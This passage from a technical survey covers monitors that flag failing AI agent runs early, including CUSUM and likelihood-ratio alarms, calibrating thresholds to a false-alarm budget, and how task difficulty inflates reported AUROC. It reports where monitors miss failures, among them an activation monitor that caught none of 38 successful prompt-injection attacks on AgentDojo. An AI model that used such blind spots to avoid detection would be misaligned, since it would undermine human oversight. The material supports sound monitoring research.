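To study this effect, Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless rule on 1,002 runs with deliberately injected failures. The memoryless rule measures how far the current step is from typical healthy steps, without accumulating evidence from earlier steps.

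| Steps after onset | Detection rate of the monitor minus that of the memoryless rule |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

This pattern is expected with CUSUM, because the sum needs several shifted scores before it can pass its threshold. Overall, the monitor detected 645 of the failures and the memoryless rule detected 429, while both missed 300. In two collections of short runs, the memoryless rule had the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.78, and 0.67 against 0.56).

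The comparison does not isolate the effect of accumulation, because the two rules also compute their scores differently. But in the simulation, a more conventional network did better than Dubey's once it also kept the same separate sums and took the largest. How the monitor accumulates evidence therefore probably matters more than which network it uses.

In AFTraj-2K, the dataset of multi-agent runs described earlier, detection depended on how many steps remained after onset. In the part that Dubey tested, 61% of failing runs ended within three steps of onset, and neither rule detected any of those. Only 6.9% continued for nine steps or more, and the monitor detected 51% of these, while the memoryless rule detected 17%. The monitor detected 4.8% of all the failures. Before choosing a rule that needs several steps of evidence, an evaluator should therefore check how many steps usually follow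 onset.

### Failures that nobody injected

Injected failures tend to be abrupt, which makes them easier to detect. Dubey's monitor caught 66% to 86% of sudden goal changes in four of the five collections that contained them. But every monitor that scored how surprising each step was missed slow drift, because each step is easy to predict when the change is gradual enough.

Dubey also collected 30 runs without injecting anything, at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Eleven failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one its answer included unsupported material. The monitors caught only one of the three invented counts. They also tended to score failing runs lower than healthy ones, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't support using the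 monitors on such failures.

The higher temperature was part of the problem, because the monitors had learned what was normal from less random runs. But even after they relearned it from healthy runs at the higher temperature, they still raised an alarm in 36% of healthy runs. A planned follow-up of 55 runs contained only two invented facts. Dubey had set a minimum of ten, so this was too few to show how well the monitors detect them.

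A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven runs that ended without an answer, and raised no false alarms.

### Exact checks

Dubey extended the same idea to detecting wrong answers in tasks where the agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total. One check recomputes the total from the results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Neither check needs a threshold or training on healthy runs.

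| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after reading failures from these same runs, so the figures overstate how well the checks work. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, recomputing the total caught 54% of failures, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 93%. There were no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, well below the monitor's 17%.

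These two checks need the final answer or the complete list of calls, so they come too late to save work in the run, but they can still stop a wrong answer from reaching the user. A third check works earlier by testing whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of loops. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the flag came within one step of onset.

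If a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, all three checks pass, because the result has the right form and the total agrees with it. Exact checks are also difficult to write when a task has no precise requirements. A list of required calls is easy to write for an expense report but much harder for an open-ended research question, where many routes could lead to a good answer.

### How early a signal exists

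No alarm rule can detect a failure early if its signal contains no information about failure until the run is nearly over. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when an agent's uncertainty begins to predict failure. They gave five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, research questions from three benchmarks. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each call. They calculated AUROC at different points in the run, using only the information available by then, and averaged it over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

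At the final step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Flagging every run with confidence below 80 at the halfway point gave a precision of 68%, only 6 percentage points above the overall failure rate of 62%.

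The wording of the confidence prompt is unlikely to be the main cause of the late rise. During the run, Li and colleagues asked the agent whether its next action would find useful information, and an agent can be right about that while the task as a whole is failing. They therefore tried two other prompts, asking for the chance of a correct final answer, and found the same late rise with one model on two benchmarks.

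A suggested explanation is that agents often change direction, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one change of search direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. For one model on medium-difficulty tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 just before the last change and 0.82 five steps after it. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the later measurement is also closer to the end of the run. A live monitor also cannot identify which change of direction will be the last.

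*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a far earlier and stronger signal. Its probes read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two separately collected sets of runs, and this range is probably a better guide to performance on new runs. A similar test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 0.97 to 0.98.

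| | *Last Step Matters* | *Goal-Drift Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Stated confidence and token probabilities | Internal activations |
| Tasks | Open-ended research | Simulated household tasks |
| Model size | 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 7 and 8 billion |
| Time of prediction | Share of the run completed | Three steps before failure |

The two results can both be true. The studies differ in the signal, the tasks, the models and the time of prediction, so a direct comparison can't show which difference explains the conflicting results. A prediction three steps ahead may also come quite late in a run. In an average BrowseComp run of about 32 steps, it comes roughly 90% of the way through. A live monitor also has to score every step, because nothing marks the point three steps before a failure, and the AUROC at one chosen distance does not show how many false alarms that would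 cause.

Other experiments changed one factor at a time. Li and colleagues ran three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and again used stated confidence.

| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

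The early signal was stronger on the command-line tasks for all three models, so its strength depends partly on the type of task. Commands change files, which makes it harder for an agent to abandon one approach and start over. Agents also changed direction much less often on these tasks, about twice per run.

Ruan and colleagues compared different signals on the same model and task. Their behavioural scores were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth. Probes on activations had an AUROC of 0.86 in the first round for a Qwen model on TextCraft, but were close to chance for the first two rounds for a Llama model on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, the closest match to the goal-drift study, the early AUROC was 0.815. These probes predicted the final outcome from near the start, which is harder than predicting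 a failure three steps away, but they may partly have been detecting the difficulty of the task. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) also found that activations in successful and failing runs of a Llama model began to diverge early, at the third step.

An early signal can exist, but an evaluator can't assume it will exist for a different task or agent. None of these studies tested activations on long research runs, so it is unknown whether probes would give an earlier warning there. Li and colleagues found that a second model could predict failure somewhat better than the agent's stated confidence. GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. The log therefore contained some information about failure by then, but an AUROC of 0.68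 is too low to stop runs automatically without losing many that would have succeeded.

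## Setting the threshold to a false-alarm budget

Once an evaluator has chosen a signal and an alarm rule, the threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts healthy runs. A false-alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate the user will accept, and it should be set before testing. If an agent completes 1,000 healthy runs a day and the staff can investigate 50 false alarms a day, the budget is 5%. The best threshold is the lowest that stays within the budget, because lowering a threshold never delays an alarm.

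### Why the budget applies to whole runs

A small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up over a run. If each step of a healthy run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

To keep a 50-step run within a 5% budget, the chance per step would have to be about 0.1%.

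Steps in a real run are not independent. A healthy run that keeps checking a slow server may produce ten high scores in a row, while most healthy runs produce none. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that without independence, a per-step false-alarm rate of *p* over *n* steps means only that the per-run rate is between *p* and *np*. A 1% per-step rate over 50 steps could therefore mean false alarms in 1% to 50% of healthy runs. Collecting more steps does not narrow this range, so the evaluator has to count the healthy runs that have false alarms.

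Sometimes even a run is too small a unit for the false-alarm budget. If an agent may attempt a task up to ten times and the user cares about interruptions per task, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts.

### Calibrating on the highest score of each healthy run

Whether a run contains an alarm depends only on its highest score. The evaluator can therefore record the highest score in each healthy run that wasn't used to build the monitor, and set the threshold from those scores. This accounts for run length and for any dependence between steps.

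Suppose the threshold is the highest score among *n* calibration runs. A new healthy run raises a false alarm only if it scores higher than all *n*. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely, each run is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1). If the threshold is instead the *k*th highest calibration score, the chance is at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

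Five calibration runs can't support a false-alarm budget below 1/6, or 16.7%. A 10% budget takes nine runs, a 5% budget takes 19, and a 1% budget takes 99. In the invented example with eight healthy runs, a threshold of 5 produced no false alarms, but eight runs can't support a budget below 1/9, or about 11%.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on recorded runs of real robot arms, with five calibration runs and a 10% false-alarm target. The monitor keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. A successful run with a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where about one successful run in ten has a false alarm. After *N* successful runs, the false-alarm rate so far is guaranteed to be within 21/*N* of the target, which is about 2 percentage points after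 1,000 successful runs but 21 points after 100. These adjustments require knowing whether each run succeeded, which is impossible if every alarm stops the run.

The calibration has to cover the complete alarm rule. *OGAM* (2026), another robot monitor, calibrates both of its signals together with its requirement that a deviation persist. For a rule that needs two high scores in a row, the evaluator would take the lower score in each pair of consecutive steps, then record the highest of these values in each run.

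A false-alarm budget can be unusable when the score takes only a few values. If 15% of healthy runs reach the highest score, a monitor with a 10% budget can never fire. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem on agent benchmarks. With a 10% budget, 25 of its 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 for WebArena, a set of web tasks. Its clearest success was on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, where one setting detected 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

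Raising an alarm whenever a run's estimated chance of success falls below 1% does not keep the false-alarm rate to 1%, even if the estimates are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have a 50% chance. About 495 runs succeed in the first group and 500 in the second. The rule flags every run in the first group, so it raises false alarms on about half of all successful runs.

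### Average and high-probability guarantees

The limit of 1/(*n* + 1) holds on average over all possible calibration sets. A user has only one set, and its highest score may be low. With 19 independent healthy runs, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that none of them belongs to the highest-scoring 5% of healthy runs. The threshold is then too low, and the true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

A stronger guarantee limits the chance of such an unlucky set. Keeping that chance at or below 5% for a false-alarm budget of α requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

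| False-alarm budget | Healthy runs needed, on average over calibration sets | Healthy runs needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates many monitors, because thresholds that are too low will partly offset those that are too high. For a single monitor on a high-stakes agent, the stronger guarantee is safer.

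Gao warns that the stronger guarantee requires independent runs, not just exchangeable ones. Five attempts at each of 12 tasks do not give 60 independent runs. In a test on web tasks, Gao had 23 independent healthy cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, and therefore set no threshold. Both guarantees also require future runs to resemble the calibration runs. Park and colleagues, who calibrate on successful robot runs, note that this is only approximately true for tasks outside the calibration set.

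Neither guarantee covers how many failures the monitor detects. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in a tool's output to take control of the agent. One monitor that read the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

### Accumulating evidence with a likelihood ratio

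A threshold on the latest score leaves out all earlier scores. E-valuator, a method developed by Sadhuka and colleagues, combines the scores from every step so far. The scores come from a verifier, a model that rates the run after each action.

Suppose the verifier labels each step good or bad and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent. In failing runs, 80% of steps are bad, and in successful runs, 40% are. A bad step is then 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, and a good step is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 as likely. The evidence that a run is failing starts at 1, doubles with every bad step and falls to a third of its value with every good one. After three bad steps and one good one, it is 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3, or about 2.7.

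This number is a likelihood ratio. In general, it is

*M*ₜ = *p*_F(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) / *p*_S(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where *p*_F is the probability of seeing these scores in a failing run and *p*_S the probability of seeing them in a successful one.

On successful runs, the ratio is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. In the example, the next step doubles the evidence with probability 0.4 and cuts it to a third with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1. The same holds for any scores:

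E[*M*ₜ₊₁ | past] = *M*ₜ × Σ *p*_S(*s* | past) × *p*_F(*s* | past) / *p*_S(*s* | past) = *M*ₜ × Σ *p*_F(*s* | past) = *M*ₜ.

The sum runs over every possible next score *s*. The *p*_S terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Ville's inequality then says that a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative reaches 1/α with probability at most α, which gives the same threshold that Giacobbe and colleagues' betting monitor used. For a 5% budget, the threshold is 20. If each successful run is stopped when its evidence reaches 20, the average evidence when the runs stop is still at most 1. No more than 5% of the runs can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

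This threshold needs no calibration runs, but the guarantee holds only if the two probabilities in the ratio are exactly right.

### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

In the simplest case, every step is bad and the evidence doubles each time: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. With a 5% budget, the evidence passes the threshold of 20 at step 5. With a 1% budget, it passes the threshold of 100 at step 7, so cutting the budget to a fifth delays the alarm by only two steps.

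Most failing runs also contain good steps, so their evidence grows more slowly. In the example, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.8 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 3, or about 0.33, per step. The average time to an alarm is at least ln(1/α)/*D*, where *D* is this average growth.

| Budget | Threshold | Alarm if every step is bad | Minimum average time in failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
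| 10% | 10 | Step 4 | 6.9 steps |
| 5% | 20 | Step 5 | 8.9 steps |
| 1% | 100 | Step 7 | 13.8 steps |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Step 10 | 20.6 steps |

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed sequential tests that use the likelihood ratio to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. Their test assumes that one hypothesis holds from the first observation. Agents often start well and fail later, which is closer to the problem E. S. Page addressed in 1954 with the CUSUM. In 1971, Gary Lorden showed that the shortest achievable delay in detecting such a change also grows as a logarithm divided by *D*, here the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. He also showed that the CUSUM comes close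 to this minimum when false alarms are rare.

These results suggest that improving the signal usually helps more than loosening the budget. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% saves about two steps in the example. Doubling *D*, the information in each step, halves the minimum average time at every budget. Because this time grows only logarithmically as the budget tightens, a stricter budget may add little delay relative to the length of a long run, but two extra steps may be too many in a run that fails three steps before its end.

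### E-valuator's experiments

In practice, nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it with a separate classifier for each step, which predicts the chance of success *g* from the scores so far. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, the estimated ratio is

(1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π).

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, the evidence is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6.

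Errors in these estimates invalidate the threshold of 1/α. E-valuator therefore records the highest evidence in each of a second set of successful runs and uses these values to calibrate the threshold with a high-probability guarantee. With the paper's settings, a 5% budget requires at least 116 successful runs for this step alone. Sadhuka and colleagues report good results with a few hundred calibration runs in total.

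The tests covered six datasets of maths problems and questions. The runs came from tool-using agents on three datasets and from a reasoning model working step by step on the other three. The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The results below are for HotpotQA, where an agent searches for answers, with a 40% budget.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
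| Alarm when the verifier's estimated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's latest score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The first two methods exceeded the budget. E-valuator stayed within it on every dataset and had the highest detection rate of the methods that did so, sometimes tied with the calibrated verifier score.

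The last two rows do not show how much E-valuator gains by accumulating evidence, because the two methods used very different amounts of the false-alarm budget. The verifier on HotpotQA was a language model that wrote its estimate as a number. Such estimates probably take only a few values, so the next lower threshold might have raised the false-alarm rate above 40%. Combining the scores over several steps produces a finer scale, which lets the monitor use more of its budget. A finer score from the verifier might provide some of this advantage too. Comparing the methods at equal false-alarm rates would separate this advantage from the gain from accumulating evidence. A 40% budget is also far too high for most uses.

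On the MATH dataset with a 30% false-alarm budget, E-valuator stopped failing solutions after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. In another test on MATH, it used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because it also stopped some correct solutions.

### A simpler monitor does nearly as well

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests whether the likelihood ratio is necessary. Its CRC monitor, named after conformal risk control, raises an alarm when the latest safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

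(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *k* is the number of alarms among *n* safe calibration runs. This is the average guarantee described above. A second version, called UCB for upper confidence bound, gives the high-probability guarantee instead.

The study compares both with two versions of E-valuator, one with the threshold 1/α and one with a calibrated threshold. The tests use maths solutions, conversations in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful responses, but no tool-using agents. The version with the threshold 1/α exceeded false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% on maths solutions from one of the two models, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The guarantees of the other three monitors held.

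On maths solutions, the calibrated E-valuator and the UCB monitor detected about the same share of failures, and CRC detected more than UCB. The calibrated E-valuator detected the largest share in conversations, while the two simple monitors, UCB and CRC, detected more than it did in single responses. The simple monitors fired earlier than the E-valuator on all three types of output, and on maths they flagged failures about halfway through the solution.

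The average delay again excludes missed failures. According to the study, the E-valuators detected more failures on maths but fired later, so their average may be longer because it includes harder cases. This explanation is less likely for the single responses, where the simple monitors detected more failures and still fired earlier.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order on five of their six datasets, where E-valuator fired earlier than a calibrated threshold on the latest score. The two studies used different verifiers and measured delay differently, one in steps and the other as a share of the response. Verifier quality is a likely reason for the disagreement. If the verifier is strong, the latest score may already summarise the run, so earlier scores add little. On Mistral's maths solutions, with a false-alarm budget of about 30%, the later study had a detection rate above 90%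 using its verifier but only about 50% using the model's own token probabilities.

| | Likelihood ratio, threshold 1/α | E-valuator, calibrated threshold | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | All scores so far | All scores so far | Latest score |
| Main assumption | The ratio is exact | Successful runs are independent | Successful runs are exchangeable |
| False-alarm guarantee | For each run, at any length | With high probability | On average |
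| Labelled runs needed | Failing and successful runs to estimate the ratio | The same, plus more successful runs for the threshold | Successful runs only |
| Detection | High, but sometimes over budget | Best with weak verifiers | Similar with strong verifiers |
| Timing | Later than CRC in the 2026 comparison | Mixed results | Earlier in the 2026 comparison |

A sensible approach is to calibrate a threshold on the latest score first, and move to a likelihood ratio only if it detects more failures, or detects them earlier, at the same measured false-alarm rate. Both studies used fairly short sequences, so their results may not carry over to long runs. In Dubey's tests on agent runs, a monitor that accumulated evidence had its largest advantage when nine or more steps followed the onset.

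### Simple rules that feed a bet

E-valuator and CRC both start with a score from some other model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn the signal as well, in a form that people can read. Their method has three parts:

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no conditions that a program can check at each step, such as whether a tool call failed or the agent repeated an action. After expansion into counts over different parts of the run, there are 5,356 conditions.
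2. A search combines these conditions into rules. A rule might hold when the agent repeats an action *and* the call fails. The signal *X*ₜ is 1 if any rule holds at step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The search looks for rules that hold in a small share of steps in most successful runs and in a large share in most failing ones.
3. A betting process accumulates the signal, and the monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α.

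At each step, the process multiplies the evidence by

exp(λ*X*ₜ) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(λ)),

where *p* is a reference level between the shares typical of successful and failing runs, and λ sets the size of the bet. If *X*ₜ is 1 with probability *p*, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, as with the likelihood ratio.

In the experiment, a small coding agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with 180 used for learning the rules and 120 for testing. The search chose seven rules, and the settings were *p* = 0.78, λ = 0.33 and α = 0.01. A step on which a rule holds multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and any other step multiplies it by 0.77, so one step where no rule holds cancels about four where one does. Even if a rule holds at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 100, so the monitor, which is designed for runs of up to 500 steps, can't fire in a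 run of fewer than 73. If rules hold at 88% of steps, reaching the threshold takes about 190 steps.

In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs (29.6%) and 3 of 22 successful ones (13.6%), which saved 34.5% of tokens. Of the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs. The success rate rose because the monitor removed failing runs, while the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19.

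The α of 1% covers only the false-alarm risk from the betting process. There is also a risk that the signal will be on more often in a new successful run than it was in most of the training runs. The chosen settings allowed 10% of successful training runs to exceed the learned level, so the limit on false alarms would be about 11% even under ideal conditions. The false-alarm rate in the test runs was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the guarantee.

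The guarantee also covers missed failures, which is unusual. However, the settings allowed the signal to be too weak in 60% of failing training runs, so the guaranteed detection rate could be at most about 40%. Both the false-alarm and missed-failure parts assume that new successful and failing runs each resemble earlier runs of the same kind. They also assume that replacing some training runs would not change the learned signal much, which lets the method learn its rules and set its threshold on the same runs. The guarantee does not cover what happens after an intervention, such as whether a stronger model could finish the task.

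### When to limit missed failures instead

A false-alarm budget suits an agent whose failures do little more than waste computation. If the agent can send payments or delete records, and a person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The user should instead set a maximum miss rate and accept the false-alarm rate that results.

To limit missed failures instead of false alarms, the evaluator calibrates the same way on failing runs. The evaluator records the highest score in each run and sets the threshold just below the lowest of these values. If *n* failing calibration runs and a new failing run are exchangeable, the chance of missing the new one is at most 1/(*n* + 1). A 5% limit therefore requires 19 failing runs, which may be hard to collect for a rare failure.

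The resulting false-alarm rate can be very high. In the first invented example, the four failing runs had highest scores of 9, 6, 4 and 0. Run D scored 0 because it never repeated an action, so a monitor that must catch all four has to alarm on every run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found the same trade-off on maths solutions, where thresholds set for a low miss rate caused many false alarms.

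According to that study, sequential tests such as E-valuator can limit only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit misses instead. The test would then gather evidence that a run is succeeding and clear the run once the evidence is strong enough. It would never clear more than a share α of failing runs. This gives no early alarm, because a run that hasn't been cleared isn't necessarily failing, but a user could block payments until the test clears the run.

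Alarms that come too late can still satisfy a limit on misses, because an alarm raised after a harmful action, such as a bank transfer, counts as a detection. The evaluator can instead count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes before the harmful action. To calibrate the threshold under this rule, the evaluator records the highest score before that action rather than the highest score in the whole run.

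## Separating failure signals from task difficulty and run length

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't show what the monitor is responding to. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a monitor that only detects hard tasks will give most failing runs a higher score than most successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once.

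Suppose a predictor uses no data from the runs and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, so there are 100 pairs of a failing and a successful run.

| Failing run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Higher score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failing run | 81 |
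| Easier task | Harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Successful run | 0 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The points add up to 90, so AUROC is 0.90. But all 18 pairs from the same task are ties, so AUROC within each task is 0.50. A monitor using this predictor could only stop every attempt at a task or none of them. If it stopped the attempts at the harder task, it would also stop the one that succeeds.

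### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC uses every pair of a failing and a successful run. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. The two are related by

*A*_pooled = *w* × *A*_within + (1 − *w*) × *A*_cross,

where *A*_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs and *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent. If *F*ᵤ runs failed and *S*ᵤ succeeded for each combination *u* of task and agent, then

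*w* = Σ *F*ᵤ*S*ᵤ / (Σ *F*ᵤ × Σ *S*ᵤ).

In the Django example, *w* is 0.18 and *A*_cross is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The share of pairs that come from the same task shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. With 50 tasks like the easier one and 50 like the harder one, there would be 500 failing and 500 successful runs, or 250,000 pairs. Of these, 900 (0.36%) would come from the same task, and the predictor's pooled AUROC would still be 0.90. In one of the study's own collections, with 500 tasks and ten runs of each, the share was 0.068%. It was even smaller in the other collections for which the study gives a figure, so in each of them more than 99.93% of pairs came from different combinations of task and model. In the collections with only one model, all of those pairs compare different tasks.

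Same-task pairs have so little weight in pooled AUROC that raising within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add only about 0.0003 to the pooled score if cross-task performance stayed the same. A monitor that detects failure signals in runs well would probably rank some cross-task pairs better too, but the pooled score can't show whether an improvement came from detecting those signals or from recognising the tasks.

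If each task has only one run, *w* is zero and the data contain no direct evidence about within-task ranking. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much pooled and within-problem scores can differ, using single text responses to maths problems rather than agent runs. A classifier that read a model's activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496 on 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found, for text responses, that scores across questions overstate how well a predictor ranks answers to the same question.

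### Early monitors are close to chance within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected benchmarks in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. They compared their monitors with a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the same task, without using any information from the run itself. The oracle can't work on a new task because it needs the outcomes of earlier attempts, but it shows how high a pooled score can go without any monitoring.

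| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Oracle, pooled | Monitor, pooled | Monitor, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, coding | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |
| SWE-rebench, coding | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench, assistant tasks | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.985 (median over models) | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The monitors' scores are based on the first 2 to 5 turns of each run on SWE-agent and the first 2 to 20 on SWE-rebench. The oracle assigns every attempt at a task that task's average failure rate, so its score within a task is necessarily 0.50. Its pooled scores match or exceed the 0.85 to 0.94 reported for several published predictors.

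On LiveClawBench, the pairs of runs compared in a pooled AUROC can differ in model as well as task. A predictor given only the task's difficulty tier and subject area had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while one given only the model's name had 0.568, so most of the pooled signal came from the tasks.

A fourth collection contains ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks by each of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Because the weights of both models are public, the researchers could also test probes on activations. They also tested three monitors that other groups had designed:

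| Monitor | Runs | Time of prediction | Pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state monitor | SWE-agent | After one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | Before the agent acts | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | End of run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor | SWE-rebench | Late in the run | 0.58–0.60 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Activation probes | Qwen | After 1 to 10 turns | – | 0.509 on average |
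| Activation probes | Laguna | After 1 to 10 turns | – | 0.513 on average |

EarlyEval, a public system that predicts outcomes early to make benchmarks cheaper to run, is the clearest example of a score that can't reflect how a run is going. Its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

The finite-state monitor comes from *Automata from Agent Traces* and maps the states an agent passes through. Its code was unavailable, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799, which suggests the copy is faithful. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was barely above chance.

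The probe results make it more likely that the early signal Ruan and colleagues found in activations partly reflected task difficulty. Activations on the coding tasks identified the code repository almost perfectly (AUROC up to 1.00), so a probe can easily learn which projects are hard. However, the new study did not re-run their probes, and its own were simple linear classifiers on two models. For Laguna, the new study had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

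### The signal grows later in the run

On SWE-agent, within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20. Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the changing sample could explain some of that rise. The researchers therefore followed a fixed set of 63,657 runs that all reached at least ten turns, and AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed at chance through 20 turns.

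The model probably explains part of the difference, since the SWE-agent runs used older Llama models and SWE-rebench used a stronger one. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66. AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that capability itself hides the signal, but a good result on a weak agent may not carry over to a more capable one.

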